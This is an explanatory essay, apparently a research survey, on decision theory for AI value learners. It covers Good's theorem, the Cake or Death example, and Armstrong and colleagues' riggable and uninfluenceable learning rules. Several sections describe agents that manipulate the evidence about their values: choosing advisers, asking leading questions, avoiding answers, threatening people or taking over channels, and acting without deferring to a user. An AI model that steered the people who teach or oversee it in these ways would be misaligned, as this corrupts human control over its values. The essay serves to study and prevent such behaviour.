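The proof starts with the act A that the agent would choose now. After any result e<sub>k</sub>, the best available act is at least as good as A, because A is still available. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much, averaged over the possible results, as choosing A now. It is worth strictly more unless some single act would be best, or tied for best, after every result that might occur. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sums up the comparison by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

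The proof covers uncertainty about values as well as about ordinary facts. A value learner can treat "cake is correct" and "death is correct" as two possible states of the world, and score each act in each state by the utility function that is correct in that state.

| Act | Score if the answer is "cake" | Score if the answer is "death" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three deaths | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

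The value of acting now is 1.5, the larger of the two averages. The value of asking is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, the average of the best scores in the two answer columns.

The theorem also covers unreliable answers. If the programmer gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, an agent that hears "cake" and bakes one expects 0.9, and an agent that hears "death" and causes three expects 2.7, so asking gives an expected utility of 1.8. At 70 per cent reliability, an agent that hears "cake" still expects more from three deaths (0.3 × 3 = 0.9) than from the cake (0.7). It would cause the deaths whatever it heard, so it gains nothing by asking. Asking never lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent can ignore the answer.

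That freedom matters when the person who answers wants the agent to obey. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses a personal assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user, Alice. Rob wants whatever Alice wants, and believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the booking and Alice accepts exactly when she would benefit, she accepts with probability 0.6 and gains 30 on average when she does, so proposing has an expected utility of 18.

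Now suppose that Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90, and that Alice's answer has a small chance of being misleading. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring, which means doing whatever Alice says, is worth 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable, but less than 40 if the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob then does better to book without asking. Neth points out that this is compatible with Good's theorem, because Rob would not lose by hearing the answer if it could still choose freely afterwards, whereas deferring means giving up the option of booking after Alice refuses. An agent can therefore value evidence about someone's preferences without being willing to follow that person's instructions.

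### The conditions of the theorem

Good's proof uses the same acts, probabilities and scores on both sides of the comparison. This builds in several conditions:

- Looking does not alter the facts that the agent is trying to learn.
- Looking costs nothing, and leaves the available acts and their worth in each state unchanged.
- The agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act.
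- The agent has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility.

Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate how looking can alter the facts. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, he is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

Value learners are especially likely to break this condition, because people's answers depend on who asks, how and when. Neth adds that a proposal may change the preferences it was meant to discover, which gives an agent a reason to make people easier to satisfy. In Cake or Death, the condition fails if the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake" but its rule keeps the probabilities at 50–50 until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, even with the correct formula. This is a more sophisticated version of the problem. Under this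 rule, asking does more than reveal which function is correct, because it raises the probability that cake is correct from one half to 1.

Looking can change what an act is worth even if it doesn't change the facts. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography has good reason not to read a plot summary before choosing between them, because it would spoil the novel. A commenter on Schwarz's essay replies that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act. If so, looking changes which acts are available, and the theorem does not apply.

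A less obvious counterexample involves a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no information about them, and puts a dollar in that box. If you choose without information, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone who has seen the contents then offers you a free note saying which box to take, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is true. Reading it would not change what is in the boxes, but you would follow its advice, so your expected payoff would fall to 90 cents. Schwarz argues that you should leave the note unread if you judge acts by what they cause. You do better without it because the psychologist put the dollar in the box you would choose without information.

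The agent must be certain that it will be rational in the future, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In one of Skyrms's examples, a captor is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you update on the opposite of whatever you observe. Suppose there is a chance q of such a reversal in Cake or Death. If it happens, the agent does the wrong thing whichever answer it hears, and scores 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 2 × (1 − q), and an agent that puts q above one quarter should not ask.

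Neth argues that capable agents will not meet this requirement. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it, and an agent that understands that it is a physical system will accept that its updating might fail. Neth cites his earlier result that any positive probability of such a failure makes it rational to reject free information in some situation. The agent need not reject it often, and if q is small in the example, asking is still clearly better. But the result rules out a guarantee that an agent will always want to learn, and the proposal Neth criticizes relies on one.

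Some agents avoid information because they follow a different decision theory. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, may refuse evidence because it might be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities where it lacks the information for exact ones may do the same. Designers could avoid the problem by not building such agents, but Neth considers that a real drawback, since many people are cautious in these ways and may want their machines to be too.

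The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a thousand dollars visible in another. Suppose the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents who get this offer. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, and agents who take both usually find the closed box empty. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so the agent declines to look.

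### Refining values by thinking

An agent may also change its mind just by thinking, without observing anything. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds in this case if the agent regards the coming change as a real improvement in its information, meaning that it would adopt its future probabilities now if it knew what they would be. This requirement is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle.

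London and Mohseni's theorem on refinement is the counterpart for values. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and each sees only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection, they notice that "divide the orange" covers different arrangements. The arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind for its zest, so giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both better than an unspecified split.

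Formally, the agent starts with an act A and splits it into two finer acts, A with B<sub>1</sub> and A with B<sub>2</sub>. It does not know in advance how it will value them. Let u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> be the utilities that it will give them after reflection, and q the probability that it will then give to B<sub>1</sub> if A happens. The refinement reflection principle requires that

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\,\right]$$

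where U<sub>0</sub>(A) is the agent's present valuation of A and the right-hand side is the valuation it expects to have after reflection. If the agent expected to think better of A later, it should think better of A now. London and Mohseni also assume that the agent gives some positive probability to finding that u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> differ.

Under these conditions, refining the act that currently looks best has strictly positive expected value. The proof resembles Good's. The larger of u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> is never less than a weighted average of the two, and it is greater whenever they differ and both weights are positive. Suppose the arborist values an unspecified division at 5 and expects to find on reflection that one arrangement is worth 8 and the other 2. If she leaves the matter open, each arrangement is equally likely, so the average is 5, as the principle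 requires. But after reflecting she can choose the arrangement worth 8, so she expects to gain 3.

Good's theorem guarantees only that evidence does no harm, whereas this theorem guarantees a gain. The agent gains because it has more options. The arborist could previously choose only the bundle, but can now choose one of its parts. If the baker decided who got the seeds, the arborist might learn through reflection which arrangement to hope for, but she would still expect 5. The theorem therefore covers distinctions that the agent can act on.

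### Finding a value and finding the right one

When a value learner asks its programmer a question, as in Cake or Death, the answer changes only the probabilities of its candidate utility functions, each of which has scored every world from the start. The arborist, by contrast, has no score for "divide the orange and keep the seeds" until she thinks of it. London and Mohseni contrast their model with work from the 1970s by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who treated uncertainty about values as uncertainty about an unknown number that an agent can estimate from evidence. Dewey's value learner belongs with that earlier work, and Good's theorem is the relevant guarantee for it.

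Her present values do not cover the finer acts, so she cannot use them to judge her later choice. The theorem instead scores that choice by the values she will have after reflection. This resembles the hedonistic agent's policy, except that the reflection principle rules out the edit that agent would prefer, which is to give everything the maximum score. An agent planning this edit would normally expect its valuation of its best act to rise, which the principle does not allow.

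Refinement could also help a value learner by making some of its uncertainty irrelevant. London and Mohseni consider an agent that cares about both compassion and honesty and does not know how to weigh them. If the agent is choosing between a kind lie and the blunt truth and notices that it could tell the truth gently, it may find this option both kinder and more honest than the lie, and at least as good in both respects as the blunt truth. It can then act without settling the weights. Similarly, a value learner that found an act rated best by every candidate function would not need to know which candidate was correct. London and Mohseni prove only that such a discovery has positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for it, and often no such act will exist.

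The result also extends to settings where Good's theorem fails because other people react to what an agent knows. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, refinement by one player raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium if both players think the newly discovered payoffs might not be exact opposites. This condition fits the orange example better than chess or poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed.

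Reflection takes time, so the paper adds a stopping rule for cases where each refinement causes the same loss and brings a smaller expected gain than the last. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a loss of 1 each time, it should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 2.5.

A more serious difficulty is whether later valuations deserve trust, which the reflection principle takes for granted. Suppose that the arborist's "reflection" consists of tossing a coin and taking a drug that makes her value one arrangement at 8 and the other at 2, with the coin determining which. Her average valuation stays at 5 and the two arrangements differ, so the formal conditions hold and the theorem assigns a gain of 3, even though she has discovered nothing. London and Mohseni say that they are modelling an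 agent who specifies her existing commitments more precisely, which would exclude the drug, but their principle constrains only the average. Skyrms's condition for beliefs is stronger because it requires the agent to be willing to accept each possible result, and the arborist could reject a coin toss on that ground.

Even the constraint on the average is hard to satisfy for an agent that can choose how to reflect. Suppose it could consult either of two advisers about an act, and expected one to raise its valuation of the act and the other to lower it. Its present valuation could not equal both expected valuations, so it would violate the principle with at least one adviser.

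## Why a value learner may steer the evidence about its values

An agent that can choose between two advisers may know in advance which way each would move its utility estimate. If one candidate utility function is easier to satisfy than the others, the agent has a reason to consult the adviser who favours it. Under the composite utility function, an agent that ends up certain of an easy function can usually score well by it, whereas one that ends up certain of a hard function scores low even if it does its best. The agent chooses acts for the histories they lead to, so it favours acts that leave it with the easy function.

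To steer the evidence about its values, an agent only has to predict what people will tell it. It doesn't need to change its learning rule or want to deceive anyone. Armstrong points out that a highly intelligent learner will make such predictions anyway. If it is considering asking its programmer "Should I do A?", it already has some expectation of the answer. The better it predicts people, the more easily it can steer them, so the problem is likely to grow with the agent's abilities.

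### Staying ignorant on purpose

In Cake or Death, the agent that used the correct formula would ask its programmer which utility function was correct. It would not ask if it had already worked out that the programmer would say "cake" and its learning rule kept the probability of each function at one half until it heard the answer. Armstrong calls this exception the sophisticated Cake or Death problem.

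If the agent asks, it bakes one cake, and if it does not, it stays undecided and causes three deaths. The scores are

$$\text{ask: } 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{do not ask: } 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$$

The agent therefore does not ask. It kills three people, even though it knows its programmer would have told it to bake a cake. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

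The agent that judged every world by its present estimate also refused to ask, but it had nothing to gain from any answer. This agent wants to avoid only one of the two answers. If it expected to hear "death", asking would be worth 3 and it would ask. If it thinks the programmer will say "cake" with probability q, asking is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, which is more than 1.5 when q is below three quarters. An agent that knows little about its programmer will therefore ask, but it may stop asking once it knows the programmer well.

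The incentive reverses if cake is the easy option. Suppose the agent can bake three cakes or cause one death, and again expects to hear "cake". It bakes three cakes whether or not it asks, but it scores 3 if it asks and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if it does not. Since the answer does not change what the agent does, it has no value as information by the reasoning behind Good's theorem. The agent would still give up almost 1.5 to hear it. Armstrong warns that an agent might make very painful sacrifices of this kind at humanity's expense.

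*Cake, or death!* attributes the problem to the learning rule, which changes the agent's probabilities when it hears an answer but not when it knows what the answer would be. London and Mohseni avoid the corresponding problem for reflection by assuming that the decision to reflect carries no information of its own. In *Cake, or death!*, the decision to ask does carry information, because an agent that has decided to ask can already be sure that it will end up valuing cake.

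One reader of the post thought an agent that knew the programmer would say "cake" must already be in the world where cake is correct. But a "world" in this example contains only what actually happens, and if the agent never asks, the programmer never answers. The reader replied that a world could instead specify what would happen under each strategy open to the agent. What the programmer would say if asked would then be part of the world even if the agent never asked, and the problem would seem to disappear.

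### Learning and steering on one graph

The agent in these examples sometimes wants to learn and sometimes wants to steer the evidence. The online post *Learning values versus indifference* shows both motives on one graph, which plots an agent's expected utility against the probability it gives to one of its candidate utility functions.

Let p be the probability that cake is correct, and let the agent again choose between one cake and three deaths. If it must act without further evidence, the cake is worth p and the deaths are worth 3(1 − p), so it can expect

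$$\max\bigl(p,\; 3(1-p)\bigr)$$

If it will learn the correct function before acting, it scores 1 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, so it can expect

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 3 = 3 - 2p$$

| p (cake is correct) | Acting without further evidence | Full information first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
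| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the graph, the full-information values form a straight line that falls from 3 to 1. The values of acting without further evidence form a bent line below it. This line falls to 0.75 at p = 0.75, where the two acts are equally good, and then rises to 1. The vertical gap between the lines is the value of learning. At p = 0.5 the gap is 0.5, which is what the undecided agent gains by asking when it cannot predict the answer.

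The agent gains from steering because of the downward slope. At p = 0.5, an agent about to receive full information expects 2. If it could first lower p to 0.4, it would expect 2.2, and if it could lower p to 0, it would get 3. This agent therefore gains more by making itself certain that death is correct than by finding out the truth.

Honest evidence may move p up or down, but the possible new values of p average out to the old one. The agent gains from this evidence because the lower line bends. For example, the programmer who is right 90 per cent of the time moves p from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and the line's average height at those two points is greater than its height at 0.5. The post proves that the lower line can never arch above a straight line between two of its points. If it did, some free evidence would leave the agent worse off in expectation, which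 Good's theorem rules out.

An agent that wants to learn its values can do harm even if it has no desire to steer the evidence about them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a user to learn more about their preferences. In Cake or Death, the agent would accept any way of getting the answer that lowered its own score by less than 0.5. Neither of its possible utility functions includes the programmer's distress, so this threshold might not protect the programmer at all.

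### Making the two ends equal

A designer might try to flatten the line by dividing the death function by three, which would make three deaths worth 1, the same as one cake. Full information would then be worth 1 at every p, so the agent would gain nothing by favouring one answer. It would still want to learn, because at p = 0.5 acting without further evidence would be worth only 0.5.

A commenter on the post suggests generalizing this by scaling every function so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0 in every environment. The post's author had tried something similar, using compensating rewards to bring the two ends to the same level, but could not get it to work properly. One difficulty raised in the comments is that an agent's prospects depend on its history as well as its environment. If the rescaled agent finds ingredients for two more cakes, certainty about cake is then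 worth 3 while certainty about death is still worth 1, so the agent again has a reason to steer the evidence, this time towards cake.

Unequal ends are therefore hard to avoid, and they can arise even when the designer has no preference between the functions. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online introduction to the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, objects that giving an agent more points for killing people than for making cake is a bad incentive scheme. But in the original example, each death is worth as much under one function as each cake is under the other, and the agent can earn more points from death only because it can cause more deaths than it can make cakes.

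A small difference in effort has the same effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, an online discussion, describes a robot that must find out whether to deliver something to a person's home or office. If the office trip uses more energy and the robot's rule is that home is correct when the person says so in answer to its question, the robot will make the person say "home" if it can.

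### Choosing a value by choosing whom to ask

Armstrong's agent could only ask or stay silent, whereas the child in the example by Armstrong and colleagues can choose which parent to ask for advice. When the child knows that the mother will say "banker", worth 10, and the father "doctor", worth 1, it learns nothing new from either answer, but its choice of parent determines what it will value. The authors conclude that this is "not really a 'learning' process at all".

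If the child knows nothing about its parents' opinions, it has no reason to ask one parent rather than the other, but a slight difference in what it expects them to say gives it a reason. If the child thinks that the mother has a 60 per cent chance of saying "banker" and the father a 50 per cent chance, asking the mother is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, while asking the father is worth 5.5. A designer therefore cannot tell from the rule alone whether an agent will have a reason to steer the evidence, because that also depends on what the agent believes.

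Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both utility functions. Without this penalty, the child's choice might seem harmless.

| Choice | Score by the banker's function | Score by the doctor's function | Function the child adopts | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

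Asking the father is better by both the banker's function and the doctor's function. The child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1, and it would do so for any penalty below 9.

This behaviour is called sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy π if

$$U(h) > U(h')$$

for every candidate utility function U, every complete history h that π might produce and every complete history h′ that π′ might produce. The candidates here are all the functions to which the learning rule gives a positive probability after at least one complete history. However events turn out, an agent following π′ does worse than it would have done under π, whichever candidate one uses to compare them.

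In the table, the banker's function gives 10 even when the father says "doctor", which may look odd. The paper's example stops at the parent's answer, but the problem remains if the child's choice of career is added. Suppose the banker's function gives 10 only if the child becomes a banker, the doctor's gives 1 only if the child becomes a doctor, and each gives 0 otherwise. Asking the mother and becoming a banker then scores 9 on the banker's function and −1 on the doctor's. Asking the father and becoming a banker anyway scores 10 and 0, which is higher on both functions. The child still asks the mother, because only the doctor's function would count after the father's answer, and the child could then score at most 1, compared with 9 after asking the mother.

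### Why the definition requires certainty

*Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an online post, explains why the definition should not be weakened to count a policy as bad whenever its expected score is lower than an alternative's under every candidate function. In the post's example, an agent considers two functions equally likely to be correct. It can do nothing, which scores 0 by both, or find out which function is correct and then maximise it, which scores 1 by the correct function and −2 by the other. Under each function taken separately, the second policy has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. But it is clearly the better policy, because it always scores 1 by the function that turns out to be correct.

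An agent that finds out which function is correct accepts a low score under a function only when that function is incorrect. This doesn't justify the child's choice to ask the mother, because no possible outcome makes asking her better under either function.

One can still defend the child as rational, because it is maximising its composite function, which ranks 9 above 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not dispute this. They say their paper is about whether the learning process is bad, not whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed. The child behaves as intended if its designer wanted it to do whatever it took to hear "banker". But most designers would include the two functions as their best guesses about what is worth pursuing, and here the agent acts against both.

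An agent can also act first and obtain the justification later. In *Reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can cook or wash, and it can push a lever that determines which counts. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas, push the lever to "cooking", and stop. The trip to the lever serves only to "justify" the cooking already done, because the composite function scores the whole history by the final estimate. The robot would have done better by both the cooking function and the washing function if it had cooked and then stopped without touching the lever.

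### What steering can look like

The lever makes the robot's steering obvious. An agent that learns by asking people questions has less conspicuous methods, several of which Armstrong describes:

- Choosing whom to ask. The agent can take certain questions to the people most likely to give the answers it wants, as the child does.
- Choosing when to ask. People may answer differently when they are tired than when they are alert.
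- Choosing the wording. The agent can ask leading questions, or use a term in a slightly different sense from the person answering.
- Avoiding an answer. The agent in the sophisticated Cake or Death problem stays silent because it knows what it would hear.
- Asking what it already knows. When cake is the easy option, the agent asks only to have its programmer confirm it.

The choice of examples can matter as much as the wording. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple cases could present whichever version leads to the general rule it prefers. A more powerful agent could bribe or threaten the person answering, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

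*Proper value learning through indifference* adds that an agent could steer even more subtly by choosing the order in which it processes its evidence. This would work with a rule like the child's, where the first answer is final. The post warns that such steering would be hard to detect, because a capable agent might foresee the results of its updating much more clearly than its programmers can.

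Careful rules can also let an AI steer the evidence about its values. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out from two guards, one truthful and one lying, whether people prefer cake or death. Its instructions are to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is certain, to ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is nearly certain that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to bring about. It can then stop investigating before it becomes certain, so that it never has to accept "cake". If it is powerful enough, it can take control of the guard and force the answer "death". It can take its time because its instructions do not commit it to anything until it is certain.

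A small increase in what an agent can do is sometimes enough for it to steer the evidence about its values. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private parts of an online forum. The bot earns reward by granting access to users who have a right to it, which it judges by whether they know a password. If it can send only one fixed message, asking for the password, it cannot influence what users know. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in.

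All these agents treat an answer as settling which values are correct, however the answer came about. A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* argues that this is the whole problem, and that an agent would have no reason to manipulate people if it treated their words as evidence. For example, an agent that equates morality with a certain button press will try to press the button itself. If it instead thinks morality is only one of several possible causes of a press, it will learn nothing about morality by pressing the button.

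This is a good reply to the claim that every value learner will steer the evidence, and Dewey's formula allows such a rule. The commenter adds that nobody knows how to write down the world model such an agent would need. The model would have to specify how much an answer reveals about the correct utility function when the person giving it was tired, flattered, misled or frightened, including when the agent caused that condition.

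## When a learning rule cannot be steered

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule can expect them to change, but not in a particular direction. To prevent steering, Armstrong proposes requiring the same of an agent's values.

### Why beliefs do not drift predictably

Let H be any hypothesis and o an observation that the agent may or may not make, with ¬o standing for its absence. The agent will end up giving the hypothesis a probability of either P(H | o) or P(H | ¬o). Armstrong averages these, weighting each by its chance of coming about:

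$$P(H\mid o)\,P(o)+P(H\mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o)=P(H\wedge o)+P(H\wedge \neg o)=P(H)$$

The sign ∧ means "and". Either o happens or it does not, so the two probabilities in the middle add up to the agent's initial probability for H. Suppose that before looking at the sky, a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and thinks the sky is equally likely to be dark or clear. If seeing a dark sky would raise the walker's estimate to 0.9, seeing a clear one must lower it to 0.3.

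The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle, in 1984. In slightly simplified notation, Spohn (2023) states it as

$$P_0(A \mid P_1 = q) = q(A)$$

Here P<sub>0</sub> stands for a person's probabilities today, P<sub>1</sub> for their probabilities tomorrow, q for one set of probabilities they might have tomorrow, and A for any statement about the world. Someone who knows that tomorrow they will be 80 per cent confident of rain on Friday should be 80 per cent confident of it now. Averaging over every q the person considers possible gives the earlier result that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's.

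Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that anyone who violates it will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Critics objected that people should not trust their later opinions when they expect to forget things, take drugs or be brainwashed. Van Fraassen (1995) later answered the critics without the betting argument, comparing most of these cases to that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. Spohn limits the principle to changes that people regard as improvements, such as learning something new. In those cases they can treat their later selves as experts.

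A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" has no such expert to defer to. Which career the child becomes certain of depends on which parent it asks. The reflection principle gives the child no reason to be certain of either career in advance, so a designer has to change the learning rule instead.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's condition on the learning rule, conservation of expected ethics, is

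$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C(u)\mid a)\bigr]=P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every } a$$

As before, C(u) is the statement that the candidate u is the correct utility function, and a is an action. The left side is the probability that the agent expects to give C(u) after taking the action, averaged over the possible outcomes. The right side is the probability it gives C(u) now. The agent can still change its mind completely. For example, the answer to a question may move the probability of cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both answers equally likely.

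Under this condition, an agent that knows its programmer would say "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1. It then bakes one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

An agent can have a prior and update it without meeting the condition. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that someone tosses and leaves where the agent can later reach it. Heads stands for one utility function and tails for another. The agent starts at 50–50 and updates on the last side it sees, but nothing stops the agent from turning the coin over. If it only looks, it becomes certain of one function or the other with equal probability. If it stays away, it remains at 50–50. The expected probability of heads is one half in both cases, but it rises to 1 if the agent sets the coin to heads.

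### Statements that mix facts and values

Armstrong also describes a case that satisfies the condition and still gives the agent a reason to avoid learning. The agent is again evenly split between cake and death. It can make three of the easy option but only one of the other, and it does not yet know which is easy. Someone will tell it before it has to act, so it will make three of the easy option and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

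Now suppose that the agent can also ask a question about values, and expects a reliable source to reply that "the moral value is the hard one". Once it finds out which option is hard, it will be certain that this option is correct. It can make only one unit of the hard option, so it will score 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask. If it expected to hear that the moral value is the easy one, it would predict a score of 3 and strongly prefer to ask.

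Conservation of expected ethics does not rule this out, because the case treats cake and death alike.

| Probability that cake is correct | If cake is easy | If death is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent asks and hears "the hard one" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The condition compares only the averages in the last column, which are equal. Asking changes the agent's values within each of the other columns, and there it always moves them towards the option that earns less. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it must hold given any fact F:

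$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C(u)\mid F,a)\bigr]=P(C(u)\mid F)\quad \text{for every } u,\ a \text{ and } F$$

These are the agent's probabilities on the supposition that F is true, and it can hold them without knowing whether F is true. If F is trivially true, the stronger condition reduces to the original one. If F is "cake is easy", asking leads to a probability of 0 for cake, so the agent must also give cake a probability of 0 on that supposition if it does not ask. It will make the hard option whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

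An agent that meets the stronger condition and is unsure what answer it will get has a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the hard option is correct. If it doesn't ask, it makes one of the hard option, which has an expected value of 0.8, because three of the easy option would have an expected value of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If it asks, it makes whichever option is correct, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

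An agent of this kind seeks information about its values only to make better decisions. Armstrong thinks a designer might want to add an extra desire to learn, at least in the early stages, but this would bring back some of the old problem. For example, the agent might avoid a person who was likely to contradict its previous teachers, because the contradiction would make it "unlearn" some of its values.

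He is also unsure how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition. One idea is to start with rough probabilities for facts and values and adjust them until the equations hold. He does not know whether this works in general or whether extreme values would distort the result. The condition may be too strong to be useful, in which case a designer would have to limit the facts it covers.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable rules

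The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues expresses similar ideas in terms of complete histories. After a complete history h, the agent's utility estimate is the mixture

$$M_h=\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U$$

This mixture is also a utility function. For example, if the rule gives the banker's and the doctor's functions a probability of one half each, the mixture assigns (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 to every history. The composite utility function scores each history by that history's own mixture, so Ū(h) = M<sub>h</sub>(h).

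A learning rule is unriggable for a prior ξ if, whatever has happened so far, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid e,\pi,\xi)\,M_h$$

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the rule is riggable. The symbols have these meanings:

- ξ is the prior, the agent's starting probabilities for the different ways the world might work.
- e is the history so far, and the condition must hold for every possible e.
- P(h | e, π, ξ) is the probability that events will unfold as h if the agent follows π from this point on.
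- The whole sum is the utility estimate that the agent can expect to end up with.

With two candidates, this means no policy can change the expected probability of either. It extends conservation of expected ethics from single actions to whole policies. Comparing policies matters because a rule could otherwise prevent predictable drift and still let the agent choose its values, as *Reward function learning* describes. For example, a robot that plans to push its lever to "cooking" could treat cooking as certain from the start. Its estimate would never drift, but the robot would still be choosing its values by choosing its plan.

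A learning rule is uninfluenceable for ξ if some η exists such that, for every candidate U and every complete history h,

$$P(U\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(U\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

- μ is an environment, which specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.
- η assigns probabilities over the candidate utility functions to each environment.
- P(U | η, μ) is the probability that η gives to U if the environment is μ.
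- P(μ | h, ξ) is the probability of μ after ordinary Bayesian updating on the history.

Under such a rule, the agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, and η translates this into values. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about the environment, but not which environment it was in from the start.

Every uninfluenceable rule is also unriggable. To see this, replace P(U | h) by the right-hand side of the definition and average over all the histories that a policy might produce. The expected probability of U is then

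$$\sum_{\mu}P(U\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid e,\xi)$$

and the policy no longer appears. A Bayesian agent cannot expect the probability of any environment to move in a chosen direction, so it cannot expect its values to do so either.

### Asking the parents under two priors

In the parental-advice example, the child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer settles the question. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter gives the mother's answer and the second gives the father's. Whether the rule is uninfluenceable depends on the child's prior.

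If the child is sure that its parents agree, and considers BB and DD equally likely, the rule is uninfluenceable. The required η assigns the banker's function to BB and the doctor's to DD, with certainty. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, it knows that it is in BB and that the banker's function is correct, so it doesn't matter which parent it asks.

Now suppose all four environments are equally likely. Asking the mother leads to "banker" half the time and "doctor" half the time, so the expected final estimate is ½U<sub>B</sub> + ½U<sub>D</sub>, where U<sub>B</sub> is the banker's function and U<sub>D</sub> the doctor's. Asking the father or choosing a parent at random gives the same result. The rule is therefore unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that it is not uninfluenceable.

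Assume that a suitable η exists. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the rule makes the child certain of the banker's function. The definition then requires

$$\tfrac12 P(U_B\mid\eta,BB)+\tfrac12 P(U_B\mid\eta,BD)=1$$

No probability can exceed 1, so both probabilities must equal 1, which means η gives the banker's function a probability of 1 in BD. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely and the child becomes certain of the doctor's function. By the same reasoning, η must also give the doctor's function a probability of 1 in BD. The two functions can't both have a probability of 1 in BD, so no such η can exist.

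When the parents disagree, neither career is correct until the child has asked one of them. The child cannot exploit this as long as it knows nothing about which parent would give which answer, but *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this can easily change. The rule is unriggable only because BD and DB are equally likely. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she would say "banker". Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is worth only 5.5, so the child has a reason to choose her. Strictly speaking, if the child might find such a diary, the rule was never unriggable, because the definition has to hold after every history the child could experience.

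If the parents are known to agree, the diary does no harm, because the child learns from it what both of them would say. An uninfluenceable rule likewise remains unriggable given extra information, much as Armstrong's stronger condition must hold given any fact. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes uninfluenceable as "unriggable in all background info about the universe".

### Losing on purpose

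An agent may be able to exploit an unriggable rule even without extra information. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which side it plays and which utility function it has. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white, and its utility is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If the coin lands tails, it plays black, and its utility is 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise.

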